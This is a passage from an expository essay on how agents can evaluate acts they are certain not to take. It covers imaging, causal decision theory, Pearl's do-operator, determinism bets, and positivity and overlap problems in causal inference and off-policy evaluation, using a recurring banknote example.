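Halpern and Moses solve the problem by asking what would happen if the sender did nothing. They give rank 0 to every course of events that fits the program and higher ranks to the others. To evaluate an alternative action, they keep the past fixed, let the sender take that action once, and assume that everyone follows their programs from then on. A sender about to send the bit for the first time finds that the bit wouldn't arrive if the sender did nothing, so it sends the bit. It needs to do so only once.

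Like update, this method leaves the condition of the $10 note unchanged, and also the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem.

What would happen if an agent departed from its program can depend on details of the program that never affect its actual behaviour. Suppose one program sends a bit if the time is 0, and another sends it if it has sent no messages so far. Both send one message, in the first round. But if they failed to send it then, the first program would never send the bit, while the second would send it in the next round. An agent that knew only its own past behaviour couldn't tell which would happen.

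The ranks of other unexpected events can also matter. One ranking counts how many times anyone departs from their program, and another counts how many participants are faulty. Suppose an agent that always takes the $5 note imagines taking the $10 note on Monday. If it counts departures, taking the $10 note again on Tuesday would add a second one, so it expects to take the $5 note that day. If it counts faulty participants, a single faulty participant explains taking the $10 note on both days, so it has no firm belief about Tuesday. Halpern and Moses say that philosophical work on counterfactuals gives no guidance on which worlds are closest.

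Their rule also lets the sender delay sending. A program that sends the bit in round 1 satisfies the rule, but so does one that waits until round 1,000, because in every earlier round it can correctly predict that the bit will arrive even if it does nothing in that round. Counterfactuals make the rule possible to follow, but they still allow several self-fulfilling predictions about what the program will do.

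### Choosing the nearest belief

Dominiak and colleagues return to numerical probabilities with a rule they call inertial updating. The agent adopts the probability distribution closest to its original one among those that give the new event probability 1. The agent can use any measure of distance under which no distribution is closer to the original than the original itself.

One such measure gives the same result as the ratio formula whenever the event has positive probability. If the event has probability zero, the agent conditions a second distribution on it instead. In the banknote example, this second distribution is again the $10 layer.

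We could use ordinary geometric distance to avoid choosing a second distribution. The agent then divides the probability it must move into the event equally among the possibilities there. If the event is "takes the $10 note", the agent must move all its probability, so "genuine" and "forged" each get 0.5 and the note's expected value is $5. This measure also changes conditional probabilities that were already well defined. If an agent that is certain of taking the $5 note learns that the $10 note is genuine, it redistributes 0.1 of its probability, giving 0.05 to taking the $10 note.

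Dominiak and colleagues prove that inertial updating produces the same behaviour as Pietro Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model (2012). In Ortoleva's model, a surprised agent rejects its original distribution. It then multiplies each alternative theory's initial weight by the probability that theory assigned to the surprising event, and adopts the theory with the highest product.

Suppose an agent that was certain of taking the $5 note finds the $10 note in its hand. One theory, with weight 0.09, is that it slips on one morning in a hundred whether or not the note is genuine. Another is that it takes the $10 note exactly when it can see that the note is genuine, which happens on 90% of mornings. The slip theory scores 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 and the other theory scores 0.9 times its weight, so the agent adopts the slip theory if the other theory's weight is below 0.001. The note is then worth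 $9 on average. If the other theory's weight is above 0.001, the agent concludes the note is genuine and worth $10.

This agent has taken the note, so it has evidence about what kind of agent it is, which an agent still comparing the notes lacks. Makinson, developing a suggestion by Jonny Blamey, argues that learning something very improbable can be a reason to question the probabilities one started with, whereas merely supposing it gives no such reason.

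## Imaging as a way to evaluate acts without conditioning on them

Imaging is the counterpart of belief update for exact probabilities. Lewis (1976) introduced the method in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* while studying sentences of the form "if A, then C". Imaging doesn't use the probability of A, so an agent can apply it to an act it is certain it won't take.

### Moving probability instead of rescaling it

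Suppose that every world has exactly one closest world in which the agent takes act A. If the agent already takes A in a world, that world is closest to itself. Imaging on A moves each world's probability to its closest A-world, so a world v ends up with

P_A(v) = sum of P(w) over all worlds w whose closest A-world is v

Conditioning throws away the worlds in which the agent doesn't take A, then divides by P(A) to bring the total back up to 1. Imaging instead moves the probability of those worlds to worlds in which the agent does take A, so the total stays at 1 and there is no need to divide. *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging* (2017) likewise describes Lewis's method as only shifting probabilities, without magnifying or shrinking any.

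For the agent that is certain of taking the $5 note, the probabilities move like this:

| World | Probability | Closest world in which the agent takes the $10 note |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, genuine | 0.9 | Takes $10, genuine |
| Takes $5, forged | 0.1 | Takes $10, forged |

V($10) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

An exogenous tremble gives the same $9 in the limit, but imaging gets there without one.

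The two methods can disagree even when both give an answer. Suppose an undecided agent sometimes spots a forgery and leaves it on the counter:

| | Genuine | Forged |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Takes $10 | 0.3 | 0 |

Conditioning on taking the $10 note gives a probability of 0.3/0.3 = 1 that it is genuine, so the note is worth $10. Imaging adds the 0.6 to the 0.3, which gives "genuine" a probability of 0.9, and moves the 0.1 to "takes $10, forged", so the note is worth $9. The values differ because conditioning uses the choice as evidence about the note, while imaging keeps the agent's original probability that it is genuine.

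Often no single world is closest. Peter Gärdenfors, who compared the two methods in *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982), developed a general form in which a world's probability can go to several others:

P_A(v) = sum over worlds w of P(w) × s(w, v)

Here s(w, v) is the share of w's probability that goes to v. The shares for each w add up to 1, and only A-worlds receive any. *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases* (2016) uses a simple rule that divides w's probability equally among the A-worlds closest to w. But the shares can also be unequal, and they can represent chances. Suppose the dealer tosses a fair coin whenever someone reaches for the $10 note, and swaps in a forgery if it lands tails. Half of the 0.9 then goes to "takes $10, genuine" and half to "takes $10, forged", where it is added to the 0.1. The expected value of taking the note is 0.45 × $10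 = $4.50.

### How much depends on closeness

Conditioning on an event requires the event to have positive probability, while imaging requires a relation of closeness between worlds, as Flaminio (2025) explains in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*. According to *About Updating*, most criticism of imaging is about what "closest" means.

*Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) shows how much the result of imaging depends on which worlds count as closest. It uses Robert Stalnaker's account, on which "if A, then C" is true in a world when C is true in the closest A-world. The probability of the conditional is therefore the probability of C after imaging on A. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, one for each combination of truth values for A and C. If the world with both A and C is closest to the two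 worlds without A, the conditional is true in three worlds and has probability 0.75. If the world with A but not C is closest instead, it has probability 0.25. The ordinary conditional probability of C given A is 0.5 in both cases.

The banknotes allow the same freedom. Let g be the share of the "genuine" world's 0.9 that goes to "takes $10, genuine", and let f be the share of the "forged" world's 0.1 that goes there. Then

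V($10) = 10 × (0.9g + 0.1f) = 9g + f

| What the agent assumes about taking the $10 note | g | f | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note stays as it is | 1 | 0 | $9 |
| The dealer tosses a coin and may swap it | 1/2 | 0 | $4.50 |
| The dealer always swaps in a forgery | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| It would take the note only if it were genuine | 1 | 1 | $10 |

Every value from $0 to $10 is available, just as it was with Popper functions.

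Schwarz, in *Imaging, counterfactuals, and expected conditional chance*, calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty" for this reason. He points out that we could let s(w, v) be the ordinary conditional probability P(v|A) for every w. Imaging would then be the same as conditioning, and an unchosen act would again lead to 0/0. A more serious option is to use the chance, in w, that v comes about given A. That works for the dealer's coin. But if a conditional chance is a ratio, and the agent's program gives the agent no chance of taking the $10 note, this option also leads to 0/0. The imaging formula doesn't include the act's probability, but we also have to define the shares without it.

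### What causal decision theorists hold fixed

Causal decision theorists choose shares that reflect what the act would bring about. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a simple version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper:

U(A) = sum over outcomes O of P(if the agent did A, O would result) × U(O)

This formula requires the agent to be certain that each act would have a definite outcome. Tossing a coin violates this requirement, because if nobody tosses the coin, neither "it would land heads" nor "it would land tails" need be true. Lewis (1981) and Joyce (1999) gave versions without this restriction. Howard Sobel's theory also allows for chance, by using a world's tendencies to turn out in different ways if the agent took the act.

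Lewis's version uses hypotheses K about what depends on the agent's acts. We can see it as a case of imaging if each world's probability moves only to worlds where the same K is true. The honest dealer and the one who swaps notes belong to different hypotheses, so supposing that the agent takes the $10 note never moves probability from worlds with one dealer to worlds with the other.

Deciding which worlds are closest requires a rule for what stays the same. On Lewis's 1979 account, the closest worlds in which the agent acts differently match the actual past until just before the act, then depart from it smoothly and obey the actual laws afterwards. This stops the agent from reasoning backwards from the act to the past, for example by concluding that the note would have been genuine all along if the agent had taken it.

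Some later facts should stay the same too. Kment adapts an example by Dorothy Edgington in which you turn down lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins a draw that depends on chance. It seems that you would have won if you had bought the ticket. But if the lottery company had used a second, identical machine, 17 might not have won. We keep the result fixed when we imagine you buying the ticket, because your purchase doesn't influence the draw, but the choice of machine does, so we don't keep the result fixed when we imagine the company using the other one. Kment concludes that the closest worlds are those that best match the actual world in the facts that the decision doesn't causally affect.

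The act doesn't affect the condition of the honest dealer's note, which gives the $9. With the dealer who swaps, the act doesn't affect the dealer's readiness to swap, so the note is worth nothing. The agent now has grounds for its answer, but they are only as good as its beliefs about what causes what.

Imaging also lets the agent make better use of the inspector's record. If the agent thinks that its choice doesn't affect the note, whatever it learns about tomorrow's note also applies to the world in which it takes that note. The axioms for Popper functions didn't guarantee this. But a mistaken belief about the dealer can still last. An agent that wrongly expects the dealer to swap the $10 note values it at nothing, takes the $5 note, and never learns that the dealer would have left the $10 note alone.

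### The do-operator

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (1994) considers imaging a better framework for actions than conditioning, but objects that imaging leaves the choice of closest worlds "almost unconstrained". His causal graphs offer a more systematic way to decide what stays fixed.

Counting the facts that differ between worlds is an unreliable way to choose the closest one, because it can hold fixed facts that the act would change. Pearl uses the name "delta" rule for a related assumption, that an action changes only the fact it is aimed at. Suppose our description of each world includes what the agent is paid. The closest world to "takes $5, genuine, gets $5" is then "takes $10, genuine, gets $5", because changing the payment as well would count as an extra difference. This measure therefore implies that taking the $10 note would pay $5.

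Pearl avoids this by asking which mechanism the action overrides. In his models, an equation sets each variable according to its direct causes and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another. For the banknotes, let N be the condition of the $10 note, A the act and M the money received. N and A don't affect each other, but both affect M, so

P(N, A, M) = P(N) × P(A) × P(M | A, N)

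The do-operator stands for setting a variable from outside. To work out do(takes $10), we replace the equation for A with "the agent takes the $10 note" and keep the equations for N and M. The factor P(A) drops out, which is why this is known as the truncated product:

P(N, M | do(takes $10)) = P(N) × P(M | takes $10, N)

Pearl also writes the result as the original joint probability divided by the probability of the act given its direct causes. For an unchosen act that is 0/0, so we have to remove the factor before putting in any numbers. Even then a difficulty remains. The last term includes the probability of getting $10 if the agent takes the note and it is genuine, and the joint distribution doesn't say what that is:

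P(gets $10 | takes $10, genuine) = P(gets $10, takes $10, genuine) / P(takes $10, genuine) = 0/0

The missing probability has to come from the equation for M. With an honest dealer, M is 5 if the agent takes the $5 note, 10 if it takes a genuine $10 note, and 0 if it takes a forged one. The missing probability is then 1, and the value of taking the $10 note is 0.9 × 10 = $9. With the dealer who swaps, M is 5 if the agent takes the $5 note and 0 otherwise, so the value of taking the $10 note is zero. As before, if the agent always takes the $5 note, the joint distribution and the record of past payoffs are the same with either dealer.

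Pearl shows that do(takes $10) is equivalent to giving A an extra cause, F, which is normally idle but can force the agent to take the $10 note. F has no causes of its own, so it works like an exogenous tremble. We can give this forcing any positive probability and then condition on it in the usual way. But we still need the equation, because to build the larger graph we must already have specified what the agent would be paid if F forced it to take the $10.

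An evidential theorist might try to get the same answers by conditioning on more information. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) considers a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, where smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but among people with the gene, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to get it. An agent that conditions on the gene therefore sees no reason to avoid smoking. This reasoning fails for an agent that is certain not to smoke, because "has the gene and smokes" then has probability zero, and the probability of cancer given both is undefined.

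### Betting against the past

Imaging on an act requires a world in which the agent takes it. Suppose an agent is sure that the past and the laws of nature together determine what it will do. In any world where it does something else, the past or the laws must be different. On Lewis's account, the past stays the same and the act begins with a small violation of the laws, which he calls a miracle.

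Arif Ahmed devised bets that turn this into a problem. In one that Kment discusses, you can raise your arm or leave it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, guarantees that you leave your arm down. The payoffs are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

P is about yesterday and the actual laws, so on Lewis's account of closeness it would stay as true or false as it is now, whatever you did. If you give P probability p, imaging yields

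Raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Leave it down: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising your arm is $9 better for every p. But you are certain that everything you do is determined, so you know that P is true if you leave your arm down and false if you raise it. People who raise their arms always lose $1, and people who leave them down always win $1. Ahmed concludes that you should leave your arm down, and Kment agrees.

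If an agent that predicts its own actions is certain that it will leave its arm down in this bet, p is 1, and imaging values raising the arm at $10. The agent therefore raises its arm, contrary to its prediction, and loses $1.

One might respond by keeping the laws and letting the past differ slightly. If you raised your arm, yesterday would then have been different and P would have been false, which gives the right answer here. Kment answers with a second bet that has the same payoffs, but on the proposition that the laws, together with yesterday's actual state, guarantee that you leave your arm down. If we keep the laws fixed, the truth of this proposition is fixed too, and raising your arm again looks $9 better.

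Kment's own solution is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. The agent first conditions on that assumption, then uses imaging. In Ahmed's bet, raising your arm is compatible with the past and the laws only if they lead you to raise it, so P must be false and raising it is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, leaving it down is worth $1.

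The first step, however, involves conditioning again, so it can require dividing by zero. If you are certain both of determinism and of leaving your arm down, you give probability zero to "raising my arm is compatible with the past and the laws", and conditioning on it yields 0/0. The same problem arises with the $10 note for an agent that believes its program and circumstances make it take the $5 note, if it counts its program among the facts that its decision doesn't affect. Kment shows that his rule agrees with the evidential rule whenever the agent is certain that such facts settle its choice, so in these cases neither rule can evaluate acts with probability zero.

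The rule still works for an agent that is certain of its choice for some other reason. If the agent has made up its mind but thinks that the past left both acts open, the compatibility assumption has probability 1 and imaging works as before. In Newcomb's problem, the rule favours taking both boxes as long as the agent is sure that the past leaves each act some chance, however small, but switches to one box once the agent is certain that the past determines its choice. Kment defends this jump on the ground that the probabilities conditional on compatibility jump as well.

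Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson proposed a different correction, which ignores any outcome that the agent is certain could follow the act only by breaking the actual laws. That excludes winning $10 by raising your arm. To get around it, Kment adds a coin that someone tossed yesterday, with a 0.4 chance of heads. Each bet now pays $1 if you win and nothing if you lose. Raising your arm wins if P is true or the coin landed heads, and leaving it down wins if P is true and the coin landed tails. Winning and losing are now both possible whichever you do, so their correction excludes nothing:

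| | Imaging with the past held fixed | Kment's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | 0.6p + 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leave it down | 0.6p | 0.6 |

If you raise your arm, P is false, and you win only if the coin landed heads. If you leave your arm down, P is true, and you win only if the coin landed tails. Kment's figures are therefore the actual chances of winning.

Joyce takes the opposite view of a similar bet. He holds that an agent whose act is already settled doesn't face a real choice, so it should evaluate its options as if determinism were false. This resembles Levi's claim that an act the agent is certain not to take isn't an option. Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself. Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it costs $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false.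 By Joyce's reasoning, you should bet against it to win the dollar, which is hard to accept.

None of this affects the ordinary banknotes, because the note stays the same whether the supposition requires a small miracle in the agent's hand or a slightly different past, provided that the different past doesn't affect the printer or the forger. Determinism causes trouble when the payoffs depend on the facts that the supposition has to change. A program that treats its own output as a logical truth is a harder case, because there is then no possible world in which it does anything else, so imaging has nowhere to move the probability. Kment mentions an account by Daniel Nolan on which the closest worlds can be impossible ones. An agent could use this account to keep the past, the laws and the note as they are, but the agent would need some way to tell which impossible worlds are close.

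### When other people would notice

An agent that holds unaffected facts fixed must also decide whether other people's choices are among them. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass let each player have its own view about this. Every player gives probability 1 to its own strategy, so its other strategies have probability 0. To evaluate one of these, the player maps each state to the closest state in which it plays that strategy, where the other players' strategies and beliefs may be different. The player then gives each closest state the total probability of the states mapped to it, which is Lewis's formula.

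Their example has two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suppose that suing brings in 1 and being sued costs 20, and that neither firm intends to sue. Each thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a decision to sue would leak from its boardroom, in which case the other firm would sue too:

| Current state | Probability | Closest state in which the firm sues | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
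| A decision to sue would leak | 0.1 | Both sue | −19 |
| It would not leak | 0.9 | Only this firm sues | 1 |

Suing is worth 0.1 × (−19) + 0.9 × 1 = −1, and not suing is worth 0, so neither firm sues. The function has to pick a single closest state, so each state must already specify whether a decision would leak.

The firm relies on its current beliefs, which may differ from those it would have if it switched. Halpern and Pass describe a cautious player who considers a reckless strategy. The player might judge the likely results differently if it were reckless, but it has to compare the strategies while it is still cautious.

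They also ask which strategies players could choose if all of them are rational, believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, believe that the others believe this, and so on. If one player's switch never changes what the others do or believe, these are the usual rationalizable strategies, those that a rational player could choose while expecting the others to reason in the same way. For the two firms, only suing is rationalizable, because it is always better by 1 when the other firm's choice stays the same.

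If the closest states can be anything, these assumptions rule out far fewer strategies. They eliminate a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative, and the same test is then repeated on the remaining strategies. Not suing can yield 0 and suing can yield −19, so not suing isn't ruled out. Rationality alone therefore doesn't determine which closest states the firms should use. With these payoffs, a firm would sue if it put the chance of a leak below 0.05, and wouldn't if it put the chance above that. A firm that never decides to sue never finds out whether its decision to sue would have leaked.

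## Positivity and overlap in causal inference and off-policy evaluation

Statisticians also lack evidence about acts that nobody takes. For example, if they estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary medical records, and no patient of a certain kind ever received it, the records contain no evidence about what it would do for such patients. Statisticians therefore assume positivity, also called overlap, which means that every act they want to evaluate has a positive probability in every relevant circumstance.

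### Potential outcomes and the adjustment formula

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, suppose each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of treatment on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). One of the two outcomes is always missing, because nobody both gets the treatment and goes without it. Researchers usually want to estimate the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over the population.

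Comparing treated with untreated people directly can mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the treated may do worse even though the drug helps. Statisticians therefore compare people who share the same recorded characteristics, or covariates, such as age and severity of illness. Rosenbaum and Rubin state two conditions for this to work:

- No unmeasured confounding: among people with the same covariates, whether someone gets the treatment is independent of their potential outcomes.
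- Positivity: whatever a person's covariates, their probability of treatment is above 0 and below 1.

This probability is the propensity score.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the adjustment formula from these conditions in three steps. Let A be the treatment a person gets, a the option we want to evaluate (1 or 0), and X the covariates:

E[Y(a)] = sum over x of E[Y(a) | X = x] × P(x)

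= sum over x of E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] × P(x)

= sum over x of E[Y | A = a, X = x] × P(x)

The first line averages over groups of people with the same covariates. The second adds "A = a" to the condition, which doesn't change the average if there is no unmeasured confounding. The new average is defined only if some people in the group take option a, so this step needs positivity. The third line replaces the potential outcome with the observed outcome, on the assumption that the two are the same for anyone who took option a.

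Zivich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sample of 246 people, one group of which has no untreated members:

| Group | People | Treated people with the outcome | Untreated people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 7 of 17 | 18 of 50 |
| 2 | 64 | 9 of 38 | 11 of 26 |
| 3 | 100 | 15 of 75 | 11 of 25 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 0 |

The formula implies that about 28% of people would have the outcome if everyone got the treatment. The figure for no treatment depends on the outcome rate among untreated members of group 4, but there are none, so that rate is 0/0, which is undefined.

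Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, connect this to the fact that conditional expectations can take any value on events with probability zero. In one of their examples, people start with a score of 0 or 1, treatment adds 1, and nobody in the data gets the treatment. A rule that predicts the starting score for untreated people and 0 for treated people is a correct conditional expectation for the data, since its errors all fall on cases with probability zero. Yet if everyone got the treatment, the scores would be 1 and 2, and the rule would be wrong about every person.

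### Judging one rule by another rule's records

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would do. For example, a company might test a new film recommender using a log of what its current system recommended and what viewers watched. The rule that produced the log is called the logging policy, and the rule being evaluated is called the target policy.

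Suppose that in circumstances x, the logging policy takes act a with probability b(a|x) and the target policy takes it with probability t(a|x). If r(a,x) is the average reward, the target policy is worth

V = sum over x of P(x) × [sum over a of t(a|x) × r(a,x)]

Multiplying and dividing each term by b(a|x) gives

V = sum over x of P(x) × [sum over a of b(a|x) × (t(a|x)/b(a|x)) × r(a,x)]

This is an average over the logging policy's acts, so we can estimate it by multiplying each logged reward by its weight t/b and averaging the results, a method called inverse-propensity weighting. If the target policy takes an act ten times as often as the logging policy, each record of that act gets a weight of ten.

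The weights require b to be positive wherever t is. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study what happens when it isn't. An act that the logging policy never takes doesn't appear in the log, so the weighted average leaves it out. They prove that the estimate is wrong, on average, by exactly the reward the target policy would earn from the missing acts:

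bias = − sum over x of P(x) × [sum over acts a with b(a|x) = 0 of t(a|x) × r(a,x)]

If the log comes from an agent that always takes the $5 note, and the target policy always takes the $10 note, inverse-propensity weighting gives an estimate of $0, with a bias of −$9. It treats the unobserved reward as 0, as the programmer in the first section did.

Whether 0 is a good or bad score depends on how we record the payoffs. If we record them as shortfalls from $10, the $5 note is worth −5 and the missing act again gets 0, which is now the best possible score, so the same log now leads us to choose the $10 note. When Sachdeva and colleagues trained decision rules this way, performance dropped sharply after they shifted the rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

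In another of their examples, with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions at least 60% of the time, the method may select it even with infinite data.

### A log of 10,000 choices

Suppose we have a log of 10,000 choices by an agent that intends to take the $5 note every time, but takes the $10 note through an exogenous tremble. We don't know how often the $10 note is genuine and want to estimate its value from the log. Its payoff has a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = $3, so the average of k payoffs has a standard error, or typical error, of $3/√k:

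| Probability of a tremble | Expected number of $10 choices | Typical error of their average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | $0.30 |
| 0.001 | 10 | $0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | $3.00 |
| 0 | 0 | No average; the value is between $0 and $10 |

Even ten $10 choices can give a misleading estimate. There is a 35% chance that all ten notes are genuine, in which case the average payoff is $10 and the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, because the payoffs don't vary. With a tremble probability of 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that the log contains no $10 choices.

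A limit conditional stays at $9 as the probability of a tremble shrinks, but only because the agent already has a probability that the note is genuine. Someone who has to estimate that probability from the log learns less about it as trembles become rarer.

Basic inverse-propensity weighting does worse than a plain average here. With a tremble probability of 0.001, each $10 choice gets a weight of 1,000, and the typical error is about $3. If the agent takes the $10 note 13 times and every one is genuine, the estimate is 13 × 10 × 1,000/10,000 = $13, which is more than the note's maximum payoff of $10.

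Analysts often cap large weights to make such estimates steadier. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* warns that this can increase bias. If we cap the weights in this log at 100, the typical error falls from $3 to $0.30, but the estimate averages $0.90, so the $5 note looks much better.

More elaborate methods also do worse when some acts are rare. In an experiment in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025), the logging policy gave every act at least some minimum probability. As that minimum was lowered, every method tested got worse, though the paper's own method got worse more slowly than the standard ones. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) explains why this is difficult for a target policy that always takes the same act in the same circumstances. Its weights are either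 0 or 1/b, so the few records that match its choices determine the whole estimate.

The last row of the table corresponds to an agent that is certain of its choice and always acts on it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) treats a log from such an agent as the extreme case of missing support, and as harder than the usual case, where the logging policy never takes some actions but still varies among the others.

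### Structural and chance violations

A log without any $10 choices could come from an agent that never takes the $10 note or from one that takes it once in 10,000 times. Ten times as many records would probably include some $10 choices from the second agent, but none from the first.

Zivich and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of violation. In a structural violation, which they call deterministic, some people in the population can't take the option. For example, nobody can estimate the effect of pregnancy on heart disease for everyone in the United States, because many people can't become pregnant. In a chance violation, which they call stochastic, everyone could take the option, but nobody in some group of the sample did. No amount of data can determine the answer when the violation is structural, but a larger sample could when it is due to chance.

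The two kinds of violation can be hard to distinguish. Doctors avoid giving penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, but sometimes do so by mistake. The probability of treatment is therefore positive, but Zivich and colleagues count this as a structural violation for practical purposes. The sample alone also can't show which kind of violation it has, so deciding between them takes knowledge from outside the data. For example, if each member of group 4 has a 1% chance of going untreated, there is still an 86% chance that all 15 will be treated.

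*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) states the structural case as a theorem. If a policy never takes an act in some circumstances, two different accounts of what the act would do there can fit the policy's records equally well, and more records from the same policy won't separate them. Separating them requires either an assumption linking the act to others or an intervention that gives the act a positive probability. The two dealers were an example, since an agent that always takes the $5 note has the same record with either dealer.

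Chance violations of positivity become common when people make a series of choices. *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (Kennedy, 2017) considers an experiment that randomly gives or withholds a treatment at ten points in time. The experiment has 1,024 possible treatment sequences and would need nearly 12,000 patients to reduce the chance of missing at least one sequence below 1%.

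Many researchers overlook the positivity assumption. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 intensive care studies and found that 54 neither mentioned it nor reported checking for violations.

### Why more covariates make overlap harder

Adding covariates makes unmeasured confounding less likely but treatment easier to predict. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues show how severe this conflict is in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (2017). Suppose half of a population gets a treatment, and we record 100 independent traits, each of which 60% of treated people have and 40% of untreated people have. Each trait alone is a weak predictor of treatment, but a typical treated person has 60 of them, and the odds that someone with 60 traits got the treatment are 1.5^20 to 1, or about 3,300 to 1.

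Most modern estimators need strict overlap, meaning that every propensity score lies between some fixed η and 1 − η. This is because the variance of the best estimators includes the outcome's variance divided by the propensity score. For the banknote log, this term is 9/0.001 = 9,000. Dividing it by 10,000 choices and taking the square root gives the same $0.95 as before.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how much treated and untreated people can differ. With half the people treated, η = 0.1 and p uncorrelated covariates, the average difference between the two groups can be at most about 2.67/√p standard deviations. This limit is 0.27 for 100 covariates and 0.027 for 10,000. The traits in the example differ by about 0.41 standard deviations, so they violate strict overlap.

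A self-predicting agent that knows its program and its input is an extreme case, because its covariates determine its act and every propensity score is therefore 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for ways to remove information that predicts the treatment without reintroducing confounding. For an honest dealer's note, the program is information of this kind. A statistician could therefore leave the program out of the covariates and pool records from agents with different programs, including some agents that take the $10 note.

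This doesn't work in the cosmic-ray example, where only damaged agents take the $10 note. If we leave damage out of the covariates, the $10 choices average $3 after the cost of a reset, which is well defined but confounded. We need to include damage to remove the confounding, but then there is no overlap. No undamaged agents take the $10, so their average for that choice is 0/0.

### What the remedies give up

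Trimming means dropping the groups that lack overlap. In the sample from Zivich and colleagues, dropping group 4 leaves 231 people, for whom treatment lowers the rate of the outcome by about 14 percentage points, but we learn nothing about the 15 people dropped. With many covariates, trimming can remove nearly everyone. D'Amour and colleagues show that if we can predict from the covariates who got the treatment with a 1% error rate, and we keep only people with propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, at most 10% remain.

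Analysts can also drop acts instead of people. An agent that never takes the $10 note then considers only the $5 note, just as the evidential agent left $100 out of its comparison. When Sachdeva and colleagues tried dropping acts on image-classification and credit-card data, the method performed poorly. They suspect that it often removed the best act.

Instead of asking what would happen if everyone got the treatment, Kennedy asks what would happen if treatment became somewhat more or less common. The method multiplies each person's odds of treatment by a factor δ, which changes a propensity score of π to

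δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

With δ = 1.5, a 25% chance becomes 33%, and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. A chance of zero stays at zero, so the method never needs data on people who can't get the treatment. Kennedy concedes that the results are more descriptive than prescriptive. Suppose the agent takes the $10 note by mistake with probability 0.001. Multiplying the odds of this mistake by ten would raise the agent's average payoff from $5.004 to about $5.04, which suggests that the $10 note is better. But if the agent never takes the $10 note, the method leaves its behaviour unchanged and provides no evidence that the $10 note is better.

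*Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* reports that positivity fails for the effect of moving everyone to religious attendance, so the effect of a smaller shift is easier to estimate. Some shifts still need positivity, however. If every patient took a slightly higher dose, for example, those already on the highest dose would move beyond any dose in the records. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) estimates a range for the effect in such cases.

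Changing which effect is estimated can also hide a real effect. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, define weighted effects that compare sequences of treatments without requiring positivity. They warn that if the two sequences have too little common support, the weighted effect falls to zero even when the real effect isn't zero.

Researchers can keep the original question by using a statistical model to extrapolate from similar people or acts. Zivich and colleagues fit a model that assumes the two covariates don't interact, and it gives group 4 a usable propensity score. This works only if the violation is due to chance and the assumption is right. More flexible methods also need assumptions. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives similar scores if each branch must end with at least ten people, but lowering the minimum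 to five can bring back the division by zero.

In the banknote example, "a note pays its face value" and "every note pays $5" both fit a log of $5 choices perfectly, but the $10 note is worth $10 under the first and $5 under the second. Sachdeva and colleagues found that methods that rely on a reward model did well when the model was good and much worse when it was trained on fewer features. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) lets the analyst control how far an estimate extrapolates, taking into account how badly positivity fails. Analysts can also borrow records from elsewhere, such as other hospitals or countries. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) does this even for completely deterministic logs and new acts, but the other places have to be similar in the relevant ways.

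Bounds avoid guessing the missing value. In group 4, the rate of the outcome without treatment must be between 0% and 100%. The rate for the whole sample without treatment is therefore between 38.7% and 44.8%, and treatment lowers it by between 10 and 16 percentage points. These ranges ignore sampling error. They are narrow because group 4 is a small part of the sample. For an agent that never takes the $10 note, the whole value is missing, and a range of $0 to $10 doesn't determine whether the note is better than $5.

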